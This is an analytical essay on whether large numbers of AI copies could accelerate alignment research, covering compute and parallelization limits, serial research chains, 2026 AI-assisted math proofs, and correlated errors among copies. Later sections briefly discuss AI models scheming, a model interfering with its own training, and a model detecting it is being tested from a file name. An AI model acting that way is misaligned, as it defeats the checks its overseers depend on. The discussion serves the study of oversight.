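Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If computation and labor are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computation per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

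Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so they used the number of such experiments instead of the raw amount of computation. The largest runs had grown so much that each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

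Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments for the whole period, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

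In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson worked out the maximum speeds that different degrees of substitution imply. The formula is:

speed = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ is defined by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, research speed has a maximum. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and the speed approaches 0.5^(1/ρ).

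| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 times faster | 5.6 times faster | About 6 times faster |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | About 30 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 46 | About 100 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No maximum |

If ρ is −0.4, going from 1,000 to 1 million times the labour raises the speed by only about 15%, so the number of copies is almost useless for predicting progress beyond the first thousand-fold increase. The table also leaves out duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, getting 1,000 times the useful labour would take about 100,000 times as many copies.

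The value of −0.4 matches an estimate for factories in the United States, but Davidson doubted that it applies to AI research. Such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while automated research would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or smarter. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, while a factory cannot get more from its machines in this way.

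Davidson thought a maximum of less than ten times the current speed was implausible and expected ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. A shortage of computing power would then slow research only mildly at first but could limit it severely later. He also rejected the idea that large experiments are the true limit. He argued that training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of chips over the previous ten years, so laboratories could run fewer experiments near the largest size, yet progress had not slowed. This is a fair objection to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, though growth in the number of AI researchers over the decade may have hidden some of the effect.

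Forethought also cites interviews by AI 2027 in which researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. This too suggests that the limit is fairly soft, because a severe shortage of experiments should slow them more than that. But the researchers were asked about losing chips, and their answers may not hold for a company with thousands of AI copies for every chip it can spare for experiments.

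### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

The calculations so far mostly treat an increase in researchers as a single event. In AI research, one increase can lead to another, because better algorithms let a company run more copies on the same chips, and those copies look for still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this loop could be strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would then keep accelerating without new hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

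More recent estimates are close to the dividing line. Tadepalli's simulations, which leave out experiment compute, produced such an explosion 49% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for such an explosion to happen, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

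In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the standard equation is wrong about very large numbers of researchers. He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company can make twice as many goods by doubling its workers, machines and materials, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or copies do them at the same time, and fit the results together.

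A λ below 1 makes extra researchers less useful, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go. At λ = 0.4, a company with about 600 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell uses the example of a robot factory to show why this is wrong. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times.

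Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or machines divide, carry out, coordinate and recombine research. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. The amount of useful research effort is whichever is scarcer, the raw effort R or the amount that existing parallelization technology, P, can absorb. In its simplest form, the growth equation becomes:

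growth rate = δ × min(R, P)^λ / A^β

Once R is larger than P, adding copies doesn't speed up research until P rises. Better tools can raise P, so the limit on speed need not be permanent, but raising P is itself a research problem that takes time.

Trammell distinguishes three cases for fully automated research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

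A numerical example makes the differences clearer. Suppose λ and β are both 0.6, the amount of automated research effort grows with the square of A, and R and P start out equal. When the technology has improved tenfold, there are 100 times as many effective researchers, and the outcome depends on how many of them existing tools can use:

| How P grows | Effective researchers that P can absorb after a tenfold improvement in A | Growth rate compared with the start |
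|---|---|---|
| As fast as R | 100 times as many | 4 times higher |
| More slowly than R, faster than A | 32 times as many | 2 times higher |
| As fast as A | 10 times as many | Unchanged |

In the last row, research effort keeps growing quickly, but most of it is useless. These values are illustrative. Trammell does not estimate how fast parallelization technology improves and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

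We cannot learn the answer from past growth either. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that methods for dividing up work have improved fast enough to keep pace. R is then smaller than P, but nobody can observe by how much. In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires algorithms to improve faster than research effort. Existing evidence that they have done so is therefore relevant, but no longer enough to predict an explosion.

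Even a company with a vast number of chips couldn't try every experiment at once. Trammell points out that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and nobody could build a device large enough to store them. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, which the next section covers.

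Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI copies could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Forethought suggests that copies might even exchange internal states directly instead of writing to each other, and guesses that better coordination could make large teams 3 to 10 times more capable. But if the number of copies keeps growing a thousandfold, a one-time gain of that size only delays reaching the limit on how many can work together.

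Trammell also points out that the ceiling applies to only one benefit of automation, having more copies. Individual copies could also become smarter, and they would presumably not leave to start rival companies as human researchers do. Both differences could speed up research even if adding copies no longer helped. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to forecasts based on the number of copies than to forecasts of fast AI progress in general.

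### From capability research to alignment research

Nearly all of these estimates concern research that makes AI more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, defines AI research and development as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Even for this kind of research, the experts at the workshop disagreed on whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off.

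If the same exponents applied to alignment, they would greatly reduce the headline figures. In the earlier example, a million copies did more than 270 years' worth of the human field's work in a month. They would make about 24 years of progress in that month if λ were 0.7, and about two years if it were 0.4.

Those figures assume that "a year of alignment progress" can be measured. Capability researchers can use the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score as A in the growth equation. A sycophancy score could serve as A for work on sycophancy alone, but conceptual work has no such score, so its λ is undefined.

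Compute for experiments might be less of a problem for some alignment work. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, uses a small share of a company's compute and depends more on talented people. Many methods for changing a model's behaviour use fine-tuning. However, another interviewee suggested that training with human feedback, a standard method for making models do what people want, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Copies that test alignment methods on small models could therefore reach the wrong conclusions about large ones.

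The copies would also have to be able to do most of the work. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, using its values for AI research, an unlimited number of copies would raise research capacity about sixfold if they could do half of the tasks, and could raise it about 370-fold if they could do 90%. Nobody has measured how much human-only tasks limit alignment research, but if copies cannot judge conceptual arguments reliably, the sixfold figure may be the better estimate.

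Capabilities research has a feedback loop that alignment research lacks. A more efficient training algorithm lets a company run more copies, which can search for further improvements. A better test for deception does not increase the number of copies working on alignment. That number depends on progress in capabilities and on how many chips the company gives to alignment.

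## Which steps have to wait for earlier ones?

Some research steps cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, however many copies are available. A researcher cannot test whether a training method reduces sycophancy until the training is over, and often cannot choose the next experiment before seeing the results of the last one. Unlike a parallelization exponent below 1, these serial dependencies set a minimum time for the research. They are one reason for Trammell's cap on parallel research.

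### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that a computer can divide among them. Amdahl's law turns this into a formula:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, measured by how long one worker would take, adding workers can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/s. When s is 10%, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish 9.2 times as fast, and a million finish almost exactly 10 times as fast.

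The formula assumes a job of fixed size. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, observed in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs. A company with more copies could likewise test each model on far more prompts in the same week. The extra testing is useful, but it does not help a company that needs one particular result before it can safely train its next model.

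### Soares's thousand person-years

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this kind of reasoning to alignment. He supposed that aligning a human-level AI would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of the four faster.

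Four people can work on the four long pieces at the same time, one on each. During those 25 years, 36 other people can complete five short pieces each, which covers all 180. Forty people who never waste any time therefore finish the whole job in 25 years.

| Workers at human speed | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 1 million | 25 |

Amdahl's law gives the same limit. The longest chain is 25 of the 1,000 person-years, so the serial fraction s is 2.5% and the maximum speedup is 40. A million copies working at human speed would finish the short pieces in year 5, and nearly all would then be idle for 20 years.

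Allowing for wasted time, Soares estimated that the 900 person-years of work might in practice take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. Copies would help a great deal with that work, but they would not shorten the 25 years of serial work.

Soares was arguing against research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too few for the serial work, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. In a dialogue accompanying the model, a researcher objects that the field will have few calendar years left by then but many more researcher-years. Soares replied that this helps only if alignment needs little serial work. The researcher was thinking of human recruits, but the objection is the same for millions of AI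 copies.

Soares called this a toy model, and its figures are made up. If the longest chain took two years instead of 25, the model would support almost the opposite advice, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on how long the chains in alignment research really are.

### Why theory might need long chains

Soares thought the answer depended on the type of work. Observing how existing models behave is easy to divide, because many people can do it at once. With good enough tools for looking inside a model, a large number of researchers might even work out what it was thinking. He expected to find long chains of steps that each depend on the last in theoretical work, where researchers still lack the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals.

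His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. He thought each needed one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thought that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A later generation learns the existing tools, is less attached to the old way of seeing the problem, and finds a better one. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a few years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

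In a companion post, Soares added that alignment researchers do not "stack", so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. He said skilled newcomers tend to start a new direction instead of building on someone else's. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers whose programmes, he said, do not add to each other. One reader found this worrying because insights into the same subject should build on each other at least a little.

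Several replies challenged the historical examples. One commenter noted that they all came from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial, whereas engineering has sped up greatly in wartime. The response was that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. That seems right for the conceptual work, but much of today's alignment research already consists of measuring and training real models.

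Other people suggested ways to divide theoretical work. A field could give each theorist assistants and experts on call, or form a thousand small teams in the hope that 1% of them succeed. Assistants make one chain faster without splitting it, and copies would suit that job well. The thousand teams do something different. Suppose that only one starting concept in 100 leads anywhere. A single researcher who tries them one after another might spend a whole career on failures, while 100 independent attempts at once have a 63% chance that at least one starts from the right place. Each attempt still takes its minimum time, but the field no longer has to wait for the failures first. (Whether copies of one model would make independent attempts is the next section's subject.)

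The decades before a great discovery include all the wrong turns, so their length overstates how many steps had to follow one another. They also include delays particular to people. A new generation of physicists takes more than 20 years to raise and train, and established physicists have reputations to protect. A new AI copy causes neither delay. But it has learned the field's existing concepts from the same data as every other copy, so restarting it does not produce a new generation in the sense Soares meant. A newly trained model might come closer.

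Alignment may not need a complete theory. Some commenters suggested that developers could rely on practical methods that work for current models, use those models to improve the methods, and stay ahead of each new generation. This would avoid the 25-year chain but create another, because developers have to finish checking one generation before they can trust it to help with the next.

### Does faster thinking remove the problem?

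Copies that think faster than people can shorten a chain that extra copies cannot. Soares's 25 years are years of human thinking, and at 50 times human speed they would take six months if nothing else were involved. Waiting changes the answer. If w is the share of the 25 years that researchers spend waiting for things that do not speed up, and k is how many times faster the copies think, then:

years = 25 × (w + (1 − w) / k)

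If a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments, the 20 years of thinking shrink to 0.4 years, but the five years of waiting remain, so the piece takes 5.4 years.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 7 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 12.8 | 12.5 |

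Amdahl's law applies here too, with speed in place of the number of workers. Once thinking is 50 times faster, it takes up very little of the total time, so a company would gain far more by halving the waits than by doubling thinking speed.

AI copies would think faster than human researchers, and they would also spend less time on many of the waits in human research. Where a person waits for a colleague to read a draft, review some code or come back from holiday, a copy would get an answer from another copy in minutes. Small experiments would also go much faster.

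Faster thinking by the copies would not shorten large training runs. A chain that included ten runs as long as GPT-4's original 90 to 100 days would take at least two and a half years, even if the copies needed no time to think between runs. More chips or smaller models could shorten each run to some extent, though results from smaller models may not carry over to large ones.

Observing deployed systems also takes calendar time. Some failures may appear only after many people have used a model for months, and simulated users can replace real ones only for failures that someone has thought to simulate. Human decisions are a third source of delay, because a board approving a release or a government passing a law works at its usual pace. A company could hand its decisions to AI copies, but it would lose the human check it was waiting for.

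Copies can sometimes avoid a wait by preparing for every possible result. If an experiment has four possible outcomes, a team can run all four follow-up experiments at the same time as the first and keep the relevant one. But the number of experiments grows very quickly with each step. Running a sequence of ten all at once would take about 350,000 experiments, nearly all of them useless, and a company short of chips could not run them. This approach also works only when researchers can list the outcomes in advance, which is least likely in conceptual work.

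### Evidence from mathematics in 2026

If Soares is right, a sudden increase in labour should do little to speed up work on deep theoretical problems. The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of this in 2026. It dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

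An early attempt relied mostly on breadth. Anthropic reported in August that Claude, its AI model, had generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second attempt, Claude coordinated about 60 copies for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but by combining results from existing papers they raised the share of relevant zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

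Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16. It begins with an argument that OpenAI had just announced, which Alpöge recognized as a known method with one ingredient missing. He and Claude found a way to supply a little of the ingredient, and then saw that repeating the construction would supply more. Each step depended on the one before, so the proof did involve a chain of new ideas, but it took about six weeks instead of decades.

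The number of copies that worked on the proof is unclear. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The August attempt had very little guidance, and Claude may have improved in between. The two attempts are therefore consistent with depth beating breadth, but they do not show it.

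A better-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. It had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that smooth motion can break down. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started, and that converting the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000.

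If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, which would take a single copy about 100 years. Some of that time may have gone to OpenAI's other problems. But the longest chain of steps that the agents had to do in order cannot have taken more than 88 hours. If they thought 50 times faster than a person, that is at most 4,400 hours of human thinking, or a little over two working years. This is far shorter than the chains in Soares's model.

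The agents did not start from nothing, however. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. By then, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related work with the help of AI models. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's approach was similar to theirs, and he credited the ideas behind their approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The short time taken by the final step is therefore weak evidence of how long the earlier steps had to take.

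The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis. One number theorist described Alpöge's argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. People had already developed the concepts it draws on, at human speed, and Claude could use all of them at once. Alignment theory has no comparable stock of settled concepts, and the long chains Soares describes are about creating one. Williams reports that the proof's length and rough state make it impossible to judge so far whether it contains the kind of new mathematics Tao had in mind.

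Another result from October is harder to reconcile with Soares's view. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the primes. After OpenAI published a proof that they do not exist, mathematicians simplified it within weeks, often with AI help. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a three-page version by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, that uses more elementary, classical tools. The problem seems not to have required a long series of concepts that had to be invented in order. Much of the time went on looking in the wrong places, and many copies can share that kind of search. Nobody knows how many open questions in alignment are like this one, but it is a real reason to doubt that long delays in the past imply long chains of steps that must be done in order.

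Mathematics is still an unusually favourable case. It involves almost none of the waits that faster thinking can't shorten, because a proof needs no training run or users, and a computer can check it. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for exact mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code was valid and that it proved the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

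Reliable checking also makes the work easier to divide. Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). A copy that formalizes one step of a known proof can assume the other steps hold, because the computer will reject any that fail. Most alignment theory has no such test. If one copy proposes a definition of scheming and 1,000 others build on it, a mistake in the definition may be found only much later, and all 1,000 would then have to start again. It is safer to wait until someone has judged the definition, but then work that could have run in parallel has to be done in sequence.

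That judgement is slow even in mathematics if people want to understand a result as well as know that it is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the Lean proof with separate checks within a day of its release. But Rubinstein's readable guide to the argument, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians can accept the theorem in the meantime, but a company that wanted its staff to understand an alignment theory before relying on it would have to wait for them to read it. The three-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros suggests that copies could make the reading much shorter.

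## Do many copies of one model have different ideas?

The 63% chance that at least one of 100 theorists starts from the right concept depends on their choosing independently. If 100 copies of one model start from only ten different concepts among them, the chance falls to about 10%.

Copies of a model tend to agree because they use the same parameters. The parameters turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt start with the same probabilities, so their answers differ only because of the random picks. If a model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers to a prompt, about 80 of 100 copies given that prompt will make the same comparison.

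Copies share mistakes for the same reason. One copy may make a random slip, such as dropping a minus sign, that another copy avoids. But if the model has learned something false about how a training method works, nearly every copy will repeat it.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition on 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 large models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Picking tokens with a method that favours variety helped a little, but 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

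These scores probably exaggerate the repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, because they respond to the same request in a similar style. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much more varied those would have been.

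Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, but sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers appeared too. Running many copies helps find rare answers like these. In a million tries, a model will produce a one-in-1,000 idea about 1,000 times, but it will almost certainly never produce a one-in-a-trillion idea.

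### Ideas for research

Research ideas show a similar pattern. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) sorted papers from three major AI conferences into research areas and studied 19 of those areas. They repeatedly drew five related papers from one area, gave the titles and abstracts to an AI agent, and asked it for a new idea. They used six open models and four procedures, ranging from a single prompt to a simulated discussion between a postdoc and a PhD student. This produced 37,802 usable ideas.

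AI ideas within the same area had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for human papers. Ideas from different models were nearly as similar as ideas from the same model, and more elaborate procedures did not make the ideas much more varied. In 85% of cases, the research question already appeared in one of the five papers. The agents varied their methods more than their questions, even though one prompt asked for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

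The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers did, with a similarity of 0.92 compared with 0.88. But the study's design made some gap likely. Three of the four procedures showed the agent only five titles and abstracts, and the fourth added a tool for finding more papers. The human researchers had probably read much more, and their papers needed to cite only two of the five. The agents wrote to fixed templates, which can raise similarity scores even when the ideas differ. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

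Other studies support this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models tend to pick a prominent technique and combine it with something related. Human researchers more often make a narrower change, such as replacing a part that keeps failing or separating two effects that earlier work had confused. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) asked Claude Haiku for one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and ideas repeated even in that small group. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of non-research ideas and found that those from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ones in all five, though both models are now old.

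In *IdeaTaste* (2026), no group of AI agents produced ideas as diverse as those of human research communities. Ideas that differ from human ones could still be valuable, but in blind reviews the AI proposals scored 20 points lower than human papers on expected success and only 4 points lower on presentation.

### Keeping the best of many tries

Even repetitive copies can be useful if a company needs only one good idea. How much a larger number of tries helps depends on how the quality of ideas varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of n independent tries grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. Quality could instead have a heavy tail, meaning that a few ideas are enormously better than the rest. A simple version has the formula:

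chance that an idea's quality exceeds x = x^(−a)

The best of n tries then grows as n^(1/a), so a smaller a means a larger benefit from extra copies.

| Independent tries | Bell curve: expected best, in standard deviations | Heavy tail, a = 3: best relative to 1,000 tries | Heavy tail, a = 2: best relative to 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 10 |
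| 1 million | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |

Going from 1,000 tries to a million raises the expected best by about half under the bell curve, but multiplies it by 10 or 32 under the heavy tails. Nobody has established which curve fits alignment ideas. A method for reducing sycophancy cannot do better than removing it completely, so scores on such tasks have a ceiling. The value of a new concept that opens up a field has no obvious ceiling, so a heavy tail is more plausible there.

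The table's figures are for independent tries. If the qualities of any two tries have correlation r, the expected best under the bell curve is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, a million tries have an expected best of 3.4, about the same as 2,000 independent tries. At r = 0.9, their expected best is no higher than that of ten independent tries.

Someone also has to recognize the best idea. If the score used to pick it has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain from a million independent tries falls by half, from 4.9 to 2.4 standard deviations. Definitions of scheming have no such score, so a very good one might go unnoticed among a million.

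### When copies vote

Extra copies help far less with judgments than with searching for ideas. If a company asks many copies to estimate the chance that a model is scheming and averages their answers, the errors specific to each copy cancel out, but the error they all share remains.

If each judgment has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n judgments has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. An average of m independent judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judgments that the copies are worth:

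effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies count as about ten independent judges.

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |

The formula applies to votes and reviews, where a company combines many answers to the same question. It does not apply to copies that work on separate tasks, or to generating ideas, where one copy's good idea is still valuable even if every other copy misses it.

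The last column of the table is close to a measured value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer to each. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Across this and two similar sets of questions, the comparable figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8.

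The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. But people often disagree about these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that most annotators did not choose.

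*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can miss a correct answer that some models found. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These panels contained different models. Copies of a single model would presumably have more correlated errors, and using better models may not reduce this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes an analysis of 349 models, found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

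The effective number does not capture how often every model fails together, because, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, correlations between pairs do not determine this. For example, if three reviewers each miss half of all errors, with no correlation between any two of them, the share of errors that all three miss could be a quarter or zero.

### Copies that review alignment work

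Reviews by other copies would matter a great deal if AI systems did most alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in 10 billion. But if all ten depended on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance would be about 10%.

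*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared parameters, training data and training processes as reasons AI research may be more correlated than human research. Human reviewers also share biases, as do papers that use the same methods. A change in the models can also create new correlations between results. If a model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

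A few reviews by copies are still useful. A second copy that has not seen the author's reasoning may catch a coding error or a wrong number, because these are often random slips. The thousandth copy is unlikely to find something the first ten all missed. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Other copies may not flag the name, since they would have chosen something similar.

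For the same reason, a company should not count a million approvals as a million pieces of evidence that a model is safe. A check with different sources of error, such as an experiment or a human expert's review, could add more evidence than all the approvals after the first few. Such checks are harder to arrange for conceptual questions.

### A company of identical researchers

In 2025, *Rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced a paper co-written by Tom Davidson that defends the possibility of very rapid AI progress. The paper assumed by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. One commenter objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two people, because each person brings new ideas, training and background, while each AI is "an identical clone". The commenter also noted that models need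 exponentially more computation for steady gains in accuracy.

The post's author replied that extra copies would work on different tasks, so a model's accuracy on a single task was a poor comparison. The author imagined a machine that could duplicate a talented researcher, Ava. The duplicates would start without new ideas or training, but they could retrain and develop ideas as engineers do. A company that hired people instead would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava, and each new hire would tend to be worse than the last. The author concluded that the assumption was about right.

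The commenter accepted that a couple of Avas might produce two or three times as much, but argued that a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots. Scientific progress, in the commenter's view, often comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement.

Whether a million copies of Ava would produce a better top idea than 300 human alignment researchers depends heavily on how exceptional Ava is. Suppose the quality of human ideas follows a bell curve and each researcher contributes one idea. The expected best is 2.9 standard deviations above the human average. If the copies' ideas are average in quality and vary half as much, their expected best is only 2.4 standard deviations above the human average. If their average idea is instead two standard deviations better than the human average, their expected best rises to 4.4.

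These numbers are invented, but they suggest both sides are partly right. Copying an excellent researcher can make up for a lack of variety when the company is looking for ideas or has many separate tasks. It helps much less with deciding which ideas are right, because Ava's duplicates would share her blind spots when judging one another's work.

### Making copies differ

A company can make its copies less alike by giving them different instructions, combining different models, or training them further. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these options on seven benchmarks. It used three small models and up to 16 agents, which voted on each answer. Some agents had a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

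| What differed between agents | Best accuracy by voting | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 16 |
| Persona | 66.0% | 8 |
| Model | 71.5% | 4 |
| Persona and model | 76.9% | 2 |

Personas alone barely raised the best accuracy, while mixing models helped much more. But Yang and colleagues used three models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and they compared the mixtures with the average of the three rather than with the best one. Kohli used the stricter comparison with the best model and found almost no benefit from a panel. A company with one excellent model might therefore lose accuracy by adding weaker models for variety.

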